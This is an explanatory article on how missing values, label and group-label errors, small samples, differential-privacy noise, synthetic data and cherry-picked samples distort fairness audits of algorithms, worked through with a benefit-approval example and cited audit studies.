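# How Missing Data, Label Errors and Small Samples Distort Algorithmic Fairness Audits

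## What a fairness audit computes and the data it depends on

A fairness audit measures how an algorithm's decisions or mistakes differ between groups of people, such as men and women, age bands or racial groups. It usually reports a rate for each group and the gap between the rates. It is one kind of algorithm audit, which *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes as an evaluation of an algorithmic system for accountability purposes. Auditors have examined software that predicts reoffending, flags benefit claims as possible fraud, screens job applicants and recognises faces.

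The auditor calculates that gap from the audit data, the records used to measure the system's behaviour. This measured gap can differ from the true gap, which is the difference between the groups in the population the audit is about, so a measured gap of zero can mislead. *KAISEN* (2026) points out that in audits of clinical risk models, the same clean result may mean that there is no disparity, that the test looked at the wrong features, or that a group was too small for the test to detect anything.

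An organisation can have its own staff audit its system (a first-party audit) or pay a contractor to do it (a second-party audit). Third-party auditors are outsiders such as journalists, researchers and public bodies, who often have to rely on whatever data they can get. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the Dutch tax administration's fraud detection algorithm for childcare allowance. It had only tables that counted right and wrong decisions by gender, but the comparison between genders served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used public records to audit COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, and set off a long dispute about how to measure racial disparity.

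Some laws require audits. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool that has not been audited within the past year. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews. Officials may therefore not have checked a given audit.

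### The inputs

An audit needs the system's decisions about a set of people, a group label for each person (their recorded or inferred race, sex or age band), and a clear statement of the population those people represent. Most audits also need outcome labels, the recorded answers used to judge whether each decision was right.

The outcome label is often a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for one nobody recorded. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) discusses the example of reoffending. Nobody observes every offence, so audits of reoffending scores use rearrest, which depends on policing as well as on what people did.

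*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) counts group labels as part of the measurement, because the way they go missing changes the disparity an audit reports. Many institutions never collected these labels, and some people decline to give them. In one worked example in New York's rule, a hiring tool assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, about 9% of the total. The calculation leaves them out, but the published summary has to state how many there were.

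It also matters which population an audit covers. New York lets a vendor pool records from several employers for a single audit. The result then describes applicants to all of those employers together, so the published table is less informative than it appears for a firm whose applicants differ from the rest of the pool.

When the file does not contain the model's decisions, the auditor has to run each person's record through the model to obtain them. This also requires the features, which are the facts about a person that the model uses. A missing feature can then change the decision being audited. In simulated audits, Zaccour and colleagues found that removing unimportant features did little harm, but removing one important feature could mislead the auditor.

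### Five rates and a running example

Suppose an agency uses an algorithm to approve or refuse 10,000 applications for a benefit, 9,000 from group M and 1,000 from group N. In both groups, 40% of applicants are truly eligible, and the algorithm approves 80% of the eligible applicants and 20% of the ineligible ones.

| | M, eligible | M, not eligible | N, eligible | N, not eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
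| Approved | 2,880 | 1,080 | 320 | 120 |
| Refused | 720 | 4,320 | 80 | 480 |
| Total | 3,600 | 5,400 | 400 | 600 |

Each group's confusion matrix contains four counts: true positives (TP, eligible and approved), false negatives (FN, eligible and refused), false positives (FP, not eligible but approved) and true negatives (TN, not eligible and refused). The algorithm treats the two groups identically, so any gap an audit finds here is an artefact of the audit's data.

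In a second version of the example, the algorithm approves only 70% of the eligible people in group N. The group's counts become 280 true positives and 120 false negatives, and the other two cells stay the same. The true gap is now 10 points.

| Rate | Formula | M | N, first version | N, second version | Outcome labels needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 44% | 44% | 40% | No |
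| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | 70% | Yes |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 72.7% | 72.7% | 70% | Yes |
| Share of refused people who are eligible | FN / (FN + TN) | 14.3% | 14.3% | 20% | Yes |

The last two rows relate to calibration, a property of systems that give a score instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated if, for every value *r*, a fraction *r* of the people who receive it turn out to be positive. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that calibration by group requires this within every group. If the agency's algorithm gave only two scores, 0.727 to the people it approves and 0.143 to those it refuses, those scores would be calibrated for both groups in the first version. In the second, they would be wrong for N, where 20% of the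 refused people are eligible.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. Equalized odds is stricter because it requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups. Tomar measures departures from equalized odds by the larger of the two gaps, which is 10 points in the second version.

Only the selection rate can be computed without outcome labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) notes that this makes it attractive where good labels are hard to get. New York's rule uses the selection rate to compute an impact ratio, which is each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.84.

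Selection rates are convenient, but they contain no information about mistakes. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other, so far more of the people hired from the second group are unqualified. The second version of the benefit example has a milder form of this problem. Its impact ratio is 40/44, or 0.91, well above the 0.8 often used as a warning threshold, yet 30% of eligible people in N go without the benefit, compared with 20% in M.

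### Bad training data and bad audit data

Discussions of "biased data" tend to conflate errors in the training data with errors in the audit data. Errors in the data the system learned from change its decisions and therefore the true gap, whereas errors in the audit data change only the measurement of that gap.

*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) shows both effects on the same set of breast MRI scans, on which software has to outline the tumour. Each scan came with an expert's outline and a machine-made one, and the machine-made outlines were worse for younger patients. The researchers scored a model by the overlap between its outlines and the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the expert outlines, the gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups was 0.0399. Against the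 machine-made outlines, the same predictions produced a gap of 0.0559, which is 40% larger. The researchers then trained a new model on the machine-made outlines and scored it against the expert ones. The gap was 0.0661, this time because the model itself was worse for younger patients.

Other experiments corrupt only the training data or only the test data. Ceccon and colleagues corrupted only the training data. In a census dataset used to predict high income, they relabelled 20% of the high-earning women as low earners, and the gap in true positive rate between men and women grew from 0.08 to 0.21. Barry, Han and Demartini (2023), in *On the Impact of Data Quality on Image Classification Fairness*, also added noise to training data and found that the fairness of the resulting models changed.

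Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) ran the two tests separately in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*. In the test that matters for auditors, they held the model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random. On an income task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. Across their datasets, the measurements changed more for the smallest group than for the largest.

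Fixing a fault in the training data means rebuilding the system, but if the fault is in the audit data, rebuilding may do harm. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that trying to close a falsely measured gap could widen the true one. An auditor of a finished system usually has no say over how it was trained, but can still question, check and sometimes re-collect the audit data.

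### Chance error and systematic error

Sampling error is the chance difference between a figure computed from a sample and the same figure in the population. It affects an audit of a random sample of 1,000 applicants but not an audit of all 10,000. The sample would include only about 40 eligible members of N, so reversing one decision would change their true positive rate by about 2.5 percentage points. A larger sample reduces this error.

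Statistical bias is an estimate's average departure from the truth over repeated samples, and a larger sample does not reduce it. If a clerk's habit makes a rate come out 5 points too high on average, the error will still average 5 points with a million records, but the estimate will look more certain.

Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, scored the same predictions on 76 neck MRI scans against expert outlines and then against less reliable machine-made ones. The model that made those outlines had learned partly from the same expert labels as the model under audit, so the two shared many mistakes. Switching to the machine-made outlines raised the average score from 0.897 to 0.973. It cut the difference between the best and worst age groups from 2.7 points to 0.6, but it also cut the scatter of scores within each group about fourfold. Against expert outlines, none of 63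 statistical tests found a difference between groups larger than chance would explain. Against the machine-made outlines, 11 did, all of them for age, even though the gap between age groups was smaller.

### Missing values, wrong values and the measured gap

Donald Rubin divided missing data into three kinds in 1976, and his classification is still standard, as Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* sets out. Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of being missing. For example, a disk failure that wipes a random 5% of the agency's files makes the rates somewhat less precise but does not bias them. Data are missing at random if the chance of being missing depends only on recorded variables. For example, the agency might lose more outcomes for paper applications than for online ones, but lose them at random within each type. An auditor can correct for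 the difference because the agency records the type of application. Data are missing not at random if the chance of being missing depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything on record. For example, applicants whose income is over the limit may leave the income box blank for that reason, with nothing else in the file to show that they are over it.

The third kind can reverse a gap. In the second version of the example, suppose that 70 of the 120 eligible people whom the algorithm refused in group N give up and never return the form that would have confirmed their eligibility. The auditor drops them for lack of an outcome label. N's true positive rate becomes

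280 / (400 − 70) = 84.8%

and N, which is really 10 points worse off than M, now appears to be 4.8 points better off. Ten times as many applicants with the same habits would give 2,800 / 3,300, which is 84.8% again.

Wrong values can create a gap out of nothing. Take the first version, in which the groups fare equally, and suppose that the agency's records wrongly list 60 of N's 600 ineligible applicants as eligible. The algorithm approved a fifth of them, 12 people, so the measured rate is

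(320 + 12) / (400 + 60) = 72.2%

against 80% for M. This is differential error, meaning error whose rate differs between groups. Fogliato and colleagues cite a likely real case: surveys suggest that white Americans use or sell drugs at least as often as Black Americans, who are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. An audit that treats arrest as the outcome would then miss more of the white offenders. Their analysis of COMPAS shows that enough hidden offending could change the sign of some measured gaps.

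Errors that occur at the same rate in every group cancel out only in special cases. If the agency's records list 10% of ineligible people as eligible in both groups, the first version gives 72.2% for each, and the gap stays at zero because the groups have the same share of eligible people. If only 20% of N were eligible, the same error rate would give (160 + 16) / (200 + 80) = 62.9% for N, creating a gap of more than 9 points between two groups that the algorithm treats alike.

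Errors in group labels tend to blur groups together, which shrinks a gap. In the second version, suppose that the file wrongly assigns a random 900 members of M to N. Of these, 360 are eligible and the algorithm approved 288 of them, so N's measured rate is

(280 + 288) / (400 + 360) = 74.7%

and the 10-point gap shrinks to 5.3. The file is wrong about only a tenth of group M, yet nearly half of the people it lists under N do not belong there. Small groups are easily swamped in this way.

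The direction of the distortion can be hard to guess even in a controlled experiment. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, labels drawn too large made the measured gap about five times the true one (8.28 against 1.65), while labels drawn too small made it smaller than the true one. In tests on celebrity photographs, raising label corruption from 50% to 75% lowered the measured gap from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. The corrupted labels had evidently damaged the model as well as the measurement, and an auditor without clean labels would have reported a slight improvement.

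## Requesting the data: which cuts and privacy measures an audit can survive

An auditor who depends on an organisation's cooperation seldom gets the full dataset. The organisation may cite privacy law, trade secrets or cost, and offer fewer people, fewer columns, totals with random noise added, or artificial records. Some of these changes barely affect the measured gap between groups and others erase it, so the auditor needs to know which to refuse before sending the request.

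### Three levels of access

The smallest useful request is a confusion matrix for each group. For groups M and N at the benefit agency, that means eight counts, from which the auditor can calculate every rate in the previous section's table. The Dutch childcare allowance inquiry worked from counts like these. The auditor cannot check the counts or break them down further, so the request has to specify every comparison in advance, including combinations such as women in group N.

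A larger request is for individual records and the model's outputs. The outputs may already be in the file, as they were in ProPublica's COMPAS data, or the auditor may get permission to run records through the model. Zaccour and colleagues give two more examples. Koulish and Evans used court orders to get labelled records of the risk assessment that US immigration authorities apply to detainees. Lum and Isaac audited PredPol, a predictive policing program, by feeding it police records and comparing the results with a synthetic population.

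An auditor who gets records but no outputs and no way to query the model can only train a copy on part of the records and measure the copy's decisions on the rest. This requires knowing what type of model the organisation uses and how it configured the training. In 2023 the French group La Quadrature du Net built a replica of the family allowance fund's fraud model knowing only its objective function, and tested the replica on invented typical claimants. The original model may not have the same gaps as the copy.

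### A simulation of damaged audits

Zaccour and colleagues tested all three levels by simulating audits and then damaging the data. One dataset covered 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covered 221,702 low-income New Yorkers, and the model predicted who had public health insurance. The audits compared white people with Black people in the first dataset and with Black or Native American people in the second.

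The researchers randomly split each dataset 100 times. In each split, a simulated organisation trained a model on 70% of the records and the auditor received the other 30%, about 7,750 people for recidivism and 66,500 for health coverage. The researchers then drew 500 bootstrap samples (random draws from the same records, with repeats allowed) to calculate a baseline 95% interval for the gap, which they treated as the truth.

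The researchers damaged the audit data in five ways and recorded the share of new estimates that fell inside the baseline interval. They also checked whether an auditor would report a gap that did not exist, miss a real one, or name the wrong group as disadvantaged.

Both models had fairly small racial gaps. To test large gaps as well, the researchers changed the group labels, assigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the other group.

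The table shows the share of estimates inside the baseline interval. The auditor has only confusion matrices in the noise rows, and has individual records and access to the model's predictions in the other rows. The recidivism gap is the gap in selection rates, and the coverage gap is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Damage to the audit data | Recidivism, small gap | Recidivism, large gap | Coverage, small gap | Coverage, large gap |
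|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of records kept | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| 3% of records kept | 24% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| 1 of 18 features removed | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| 6 of 18 features removed | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| 1% of values missing in one group | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| 5% of values missing in one group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% of values missing in one group | 4% | under 1% | 24% | under 1% |
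| Strong privacy noise (ε = 0.05) | 94% | 63% | 99% | 73% |
| Moderate privacy noise (ε = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic records (CTGAN) | 3% | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |
| Synthetic records (PrivBayes) | 7% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Falling inside the baseline interval is a strict test because the interval comes from the full audit file and is therefore narrow. An estimate from a smaller sample will often fall outside it without being misleading. By the usual square-root rule for sampling error, a random sample of 30% of the records should land inside about 72% of the time, which is close to what the simulation found. The score also doesn't reflect absolute sample size. Keeping 3% of the records left about 2,000 people in the coverage data and only about 230 in the recidivism data, yet the scores are nearly the same.

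### Fewer people

The rate of wrong conclusions is more informative than the overlap scores. In the recidivism data, the model was about 7 percentage points more likely to flag Black people than white people as future reoffenders. The gap was reversed in more than 10% of the samples of 1,000 people and in 25% of the samples of 500.

Those shares look too high to come from sampling error alone. With this mix of groups, chance should reverse the sign of a 7-point gap in only about 1% of samples of 1,000. The simulated estimates probably varied more because each split had a newly trained model and the bootstrap added a second round of random draws. An auditor with one fixed model and 1,000 records is likely to face a somewhat lower risk of getting the wrong sign than the simulation suggests, although a sample that size still gives a poor estimate of the gap's size. In the simulation, wrong signs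 were very unlikely when the true gap was large.

Rebuilding the model did not make estimates less reliable for a given number of audited people. But rebuilding used 70% of the auditor's file, and the researchers calculated that the recidivism file would have to be about 160% larger for at least 90% of the estimates to fall inside the baseline interval. They also assumed that the auditor knew the model's exact type and settings, which few outsiders do.

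### Fewer columns

Organisations often remove columns to comply with data minimisation, the legal principle that they should share only the personal data a task requires. Whether this harms the audit depends on where the model's decisions come from.

Suppose the benefit agency deletes the income column but leaves its recorded decisions in the file. The auditor can still count 280 approvals among the 400 eligible members of group N, because the count does not involve income. If the decisions are also missing, the auditor has to run the records through the algorithm without income, and therefore measures decisions the agency never made. If the algorithm cannot tell eligible applicants from ineligible ones without income, and approves half of everyone, the true positive rate becomes 50% in both groups and the 10-point gap disappears. A model rebuilt from the file has the same problem, because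 it cannot learn from the missing column.

The researchers tested this second situation in the simulation by removing features, starting with the least important, and querying the model again after each removal. The estimates became unreliable after five to seven removals from the recidivism data, but after only two or three from the coverage data, where the predictions depended on more of the features. In the large-gap cases, missing features moved the estimates towards zero.

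The researchers probably exaggerated that effect by the way they created the large gaps. They assigned people to groups according to the model's original predictions, so any change to a prediction almost automatically weakened its link with the group label. In real data, race and sex are also related to income, address and work history, and some of that relation would remain after a column was removed. The small-gap cases, which kept people's real group labels, are better evidence of how much damage to expect.

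An auditor can see blank cells but may be unable to tell that a whole column is missing. ProPublica's COMPAS file, for example, may have lacked some of the features the score used. It is therefore worth asking for the complete list of model inputs, even if the organisation will not share their values, and for the original decisions whenever they exist.

### Blanks in one group only

In another test, the researchers deleted between 1% and 60% of the values in the model's five most important features, but only for the disadvantaged group. This can happen in real data because disadvantaged people often have less complete records. As with missing columns, the missing values mattered because the auditor had to query the model again.

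With 1% of the values missing, an average of 72% of the estimates across datasets and measures fell inside the baseline interval. That share fell to 37% with 5% missing and to 6% with 20% missing. Missing values created an apparent gap where the groups fared about equally and made a large gap look somewhat smaller. The researchers noted that an auditor might still reach the right conclusion, because an estimate can fall outside a narrow interval without changing sign or coming near zero.

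When auditors had to rebuild the model, only 25% of their estimates fell inside the interval with 1% of values missing, and 21% did with 20% missing. Because the difference is so small, the rebuilding probably accounts for most of the loss. The researchers tested each kind of damage separately and expected a file with several kinds to be unusable. Correcting for missing values is a later step of the audit.

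### Adding noise to a confusion matrix

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.05 the probabilities can differ by up to about 5%, and at ε = 1 by a factor of up to about 2.7.

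For a confusion matrix, the procedure is short:

1. The organisation counts the people in each cell, such as "group N, eligible, refused".
2. Each person is in exactly one cell, so adding or removing someone changes one count by 1. This maximum change is the sensitivity.
3. The organisation draws a separate random number for each cell from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has an average size of 1/ε when the sensitivity is 1, and adds it to the count.
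4. It releases the noisy counts, and the auditor calculates the rates from them as usual.

At ε = 0.05, the average size of the noise is 20 people. Suppose the noise adds 20 to the number of eligible people refused in the second version of the benefit example, first in the large group M, then in N, and then in a subgroup of N with only 40 eligible members. To keep the arithmetic simple, the other cells stay the same.

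| Group | Eligible and approved | Eligible and refused | Refused, with noise | True positive rate | Rate with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2,880 | 720 | 740 | 80% | 79.6% |
| N | 280 | 120 | 140 | 70% | 66.7% |
| Subgroup of N | 28 | 12 | 32 | 70% | 46.7% |

The same 20 people move M's rate by less than half a point, N's by more than 3 points and the subgroup's by more than 23. The measured gap between M and N grows from 10 points to 12.9, though a draw of minus 20 would have shrunk it. At ε = 1 the typical noise is one person, which would move N's rate by about 0.2 points. The review *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) states the general rule that noise grows relative to a group's size as the group's share of the data shrinks.

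Noisy confusion matrices worked well in Zaccour and colleagues' simulation, which tested privacy budgets (ε) from 0.01 to 10. A budget of 0.05 was enough for reliable conclusions when the audit data covered more than 5,000 people, but 1,000 people required about 0.5. Even at ε = 1, only 20% to 65% of the estimates from 1,000 people fell inside the baseline interval. Most of the misses came from ordinary sampling error, because the privacy noise changed each cell by only about one person.

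Both datasets had only two groups, and neither group was tiny. An auditor who wants to compare older women in N with everyone else may have only a few dozen people in a cell, and should negotiate a larger ε or broader groups. The auditor also needs to know ε and the sample size to tell how much of a gap could be noise.

Organisations can also offer noisy totals on request. Zaccour and colleagues cite an audit of recommendation systems in which the auditors sent queries to LinkedIn and Dailymotion and received differentially private totals. This gives an auditor more freedom than a fixed table, as long as the company cooperates.

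Training the model itself with differential privacy protects the people in the training data but not those in the audit data. When the researchers audited several such models, the intervals for the gaps were wider than for ordinary models, so the auditor needed more records. Removing features also distorted large gaps more.

### Synthetic records

Synthetic data are artificial records drawn from a statistical model of the real ones. They look attractive for audits because the auditor gets a complete file of individual records that don't describe real people. The consultancy Deloitte and the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit have both presented them as an auditing tool.

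Zaccour and colleagues generated 100 synthetic files with each of four programs. The files from PrivBayes, which builds in differential privacy, showed parity between the groups whether the real gap was small or large, with identical intervals in both cases. Files from the other three (a Gaussian copula, CTGAN and CopulaGAN) reflected some of the difference between small and large gaps but underestimated the gaps themselves. For the large gaps, no program's estimates overlapped with the baseline.

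PrivBayes appeared to do well in one case, the gap in true positive rates in the original recidivism data, where 84% of its estimates fell inside the baseline interval. This is probably because the real gap was close to zero, so a file that always shows parity would look accurate.

A generator usually cannot reproduce every relation between the columns. In the second version of the benefit example, the agency approves 44% of group M, 40% of group N and 43.6% of all applicants. If a generator matches the size of each group and the overall approval rate but drops the link between group and approval, both groups in the generated file will have an approval rate of about 43.6%. The gap of four percentage points disappears, even though each column looks realistic on its own.

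Synthetic data is especially likely to lose the relationships between columns for small groups. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compared real and synthetic census records of nearly 490,000 people, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. For each pair of columns, it measured how far the synthetic data departed from the real data on a scale from 0 to 100. With PrivBayes at ε = 1, the average departure was about 6 for white men and women but 16 for Black men and 15 for Black women.

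Privacy noise explained only a little of this. When the researchers raised ε from 1 to 100, which removes nearly all the noise, the departures for Black men and women were still about 14. Fitting one simplified structure to everybody was a larger cause. Fitting a separate generator to each group reduced the departures to 7 and 6 at the same setting, still about twice those for white people. Andrey and colleagues measured how realistic the records were and how useful they were for training. They did not measure the error in an audited gap, but their results help explain why gaps disappear.

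*Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) reaches the more favourable conclusion that synthetic data generally preserve the fairness properties of the original. It proposes that an auditor receive the real data, generate a synthetic copy at once and delete the original, so that no sensitive data are left to steal. In tests on three datasets at ε = 1, again with 100 synthetic files each, the average difference between real and synthetic results was always below 0.1.

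Their detailed results suggest the opposite. For a model that predicts high income from census data, the gap in selection rates between men and women was 0.193 in the real data but 0.011 in the synthetic data. With another model, the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.167 to 0.011. In the COMPAS data, the gap in true positive rates instead grew from 0.018 to 0.083.

An average difference below 0.1 is also too easy to achieve. The six real gaps for the first census model average 0.092, so an auditor who ignored the data and reported every gap as zero would have passed. The synthetic data did only slightly better, with an average error of 0.077.

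Yuan and Wang found that accuracy improved when they set the generator to preserve the link between the group label and the outcome label. That helps only with relations the auditor thought of beforehand. It does not directly preserve the model's decisions, because those do not exist until the auditor runs the synthetic records through the model. On present evidence, synthetic records are useful for testing an auditor's code before the real data arrive, but not for measuring the gap.

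### Samples chosen by the audited organisation

All of these tests assume the organisation hands over its data honestly, but an organisation that picks the sample can also determine the result. Suppose the benefit agency submits a tenth of its file, 900 people from M and 100 from N. A typical sample would include 40 approved members of N and have the same impact ratio as the full file, 0.91. If the agency replaces four refused members of N with four approved ones, N's approval rate matches M's 44% and the ratio becomes exactly 1. The number of approvals in an honest sample of 100 from N would vary by 4 or 5 by chance, so nobody could distinguish the swap from this variation.

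The same trick is harder in a larger sample. With half the file, the agency would need 220 approvals among 500 members of N, where 200 would be typical. Random samples of that size vary by only about 8 approvals, so an excess of 20 would look suspicious.

Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied how far a dishonest organisation could manipulate a fairness audit. The organisation holds the full data and chooses a subset, from which an auditor calculates the impact ratio. A supervisory authority with access to the full data can check whether the subset is representative. The researchers tested ways of manipulating the subset on seven datasets. Some methods selected real people in altered proportions, while others changed group labels and decisions, replaced people with similar ones or invented people. Invented people were the easiest to detect.

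To check whether a submitted sample is representative, the authority draws many random samples of the same size from the full data and measures how far each one differs from the full data. The submitted sample fails if it differs more than 95% of the random samples do. Lafargue and colleagues ran seven tests, most of this type, using several measures of distance. Some tests used only group labels and decisions, while others also included the features.

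| Dataset | Impact ratio in the full data | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Adult census income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Moving house | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

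On three of the seven datasets, a manipulated sample could reach the common 0.8 threshold without failing any test. Two of those datasets started fairly close to the threshold. In the third, the fraud data, only about 1% of cases were positive, so changing a few records had a large effect. These results assume that the organisation knows the tests in advance, because the researchers generated 100 samples at each setting and kept the fairest one that passed every test.

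An auditor needs the full data to run these tests. An authority that has it can calculate the true gap directly, so it needs the tests mainly to establish whether the organisation submitted a misleading sample. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors not let the organisation choose the subset, keep the right to request further samples, and insist on large ones. One way to do this is to ask for a list of anonymous record numbers covering everyone in the audit period, choose from it at random, and request those records. The organisation could still falsify the list or the records, but it could no longer simply pick favourable cases.

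### More records or more access to the model

Auditors also negotiate over access to the model. Companies may allow queries but refuse to reveal the model's scores or internal calculations. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what each of these resources contributes to an estimate of a fairness gap.

They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with selection-rate gaps of many sizes between two groups. They trained a separate neural network, the probe, to estimate a classifier's gap from its answers to between 4 and 100 queries, split evenly between the groups. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe (from 500 to 200,000 parameters) and how much of the classifier the probe could see. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only yes-or-no predictions. At the next, it also saw the raw score behind each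 prediction, and at the highest, it saw the activations inside the network.

More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access to the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. With 100 queries and a large probe, estimates from yes-or-no predictions alone were already quite accurate. Goyal and colleagues point out that a gap in selection rates is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs.

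The result for computing power applies to few ordinary audits. An auditor with a few thousand records can subtract one group's selection rate from the other's without training a probe. The probe in this experiment had to learn from more than 1,000 classifiers whose gaps the researchers already knew. The classifiers took only five inputs, and the charts comparing resources show the best of 64 runs. The finding that more cases help more than access to the model's internals applies more readily to other audits, because a gap in selection rates is a difference in how often the model selects people from each group.

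Internal access is useful for detecting false answers. In a second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different person. A probe given only the yes-or-no answers detected the false ones no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Detection improved when the probe also had the raw score, and improved further when it had access to the model's internal layers. An auditor who trusts the organisation's answers should therefore use any bargaining power to get more records, while one who does not has a reason to ask for scores and internal activations as well.

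## Choosing the sample size and reading gaps between small groups

When an auditor can negotiate for more records, the number needed depends less on the size of the whole file than on how many people from the smallest group count towards a rate. In a random sample of 1,000 benefit applicants, for example, group N's true positive rate is calculated from only about 40 people.

### The margin of error on a gap

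Give each eligible applicant a value of 1 if the algorithm approves them and 0 if it refuses them. If the chance of approval is p, one such value has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average over n independent people has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The two groups contain different people, so when the auditor subtracts one group's rate from the other's, the variances add up. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum:

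SE = √[ p_M(1 − p_M)/n_M + p_N(1 − p_N)/n_N ]

In reasonably large samples, about 95% of measured gaps fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. This distance is the margin of error. In the first version of the benefit example, where the algorithm approves 80% of eligible applicants in both groups, a random sample of 1,000 gives

SE = √(0.16/360 + 0.16/40) = 0.067

and a margin of about 13 points. An auditor would measure a gap of 10 points or more about 13% of the time, even though the true gap is zero.

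| Audit data | Eligible people in M and N | Margin when both rates are 80% | Margin when the rates are 80% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at random | 360 and 40 | 13.1 points | 14.8 points |
| 1,000 people, half from each group | 200 and 200 | 7.8 points | 8.4 points |
| All 10,000 people | 3,600 and 400 | 4.1 points | 4.7 points |

Nearly all of the uncertainty in the random sample comes from N. With unlimited records from M, the margin would still be 12.4 points.

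The last row applies only when the 10,000 applicants represent a larger population, such as future applicants. None of these margins includes error from wrong labels, missing records or a system whose answers change from one run to the next.

### How many people to request

Power is the chance that an audit detects a real gap, and auditors commonly aim for 80%. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for the number of people needed to reach that power.

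Take the second version of the benefit example, where the true rates are 80% and 70%. By the usual 5% standard, a measured gap is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that far from zero, about half of all audits would miss it, because measured gaps scatter to both sides of the true one. For 80% of audits to detect it, it has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in total. With equal numbers from each group, this gives

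n = 2.8² × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.10² ≈ 290 eligible people per group

Only 40% of applicants are eligible, so the auditor needs about 725 people from each group, or 1,450 altogether. A simple random sample would need about 4,470 people to do as well, because only a tenth of applicants belong to N. Oversampling N therefore cuts the required sample by about two-thirds. Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient split is in proportion to the standard deviation of the rate in each group. Here, that split takes 53% of the sample from N and is barely better than an even one. An auditor who oversamples has to weight the groups back to their real shares before calculating any overall rate.

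Small audits tend to miss real gaps and to overestimate the ones they detect. The random sample of 1,000 would detect this 10-point gap only about 26% of the time. A measured gap in such a sample has to be at least about 15 points to be significant, so nearly every significant result would overstate the true gap by half or more.

The required sample size also depends on what the auditor wants to show. Showing that a 10-point gap exceeds a tolerated 5 points requires about 1,160 eligible people per group, four times as many as showing that it exceeds zero, because the difference to detect is 5 points instead of 10.

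The sample size needed also depends on which rate the auditor compares. Singh and colleagues worked through a model that predicts high income from US census data, comparing white people with Black people. Detecting the 9-point gap in selection rates required 855 people. Detecting the 11-point gap in true positive rates required more, 1,379, partly because only people with high incomes count towards that rate. A 3-point gap in true negative rates required 6,540. In the benefit example, the selection rate needs a larger sample than the true positive rate. Selection rates there differ by only 4 points, so the auditor would need about 4,770 people to detect the gap, more than three times as many as for the true positive rate. To do these calculations, the auditor has to guess each group's rate, and can base the guess on an earlier audit or a small pilot study.

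Oversampling stops helping once the sample includes everyone in the group. If a subgroup has only 40 eligible members in the agency's whole file, the auditor can extend the audit period or accept a wide margin of error.

### Why summaries over many groups overstate gaps

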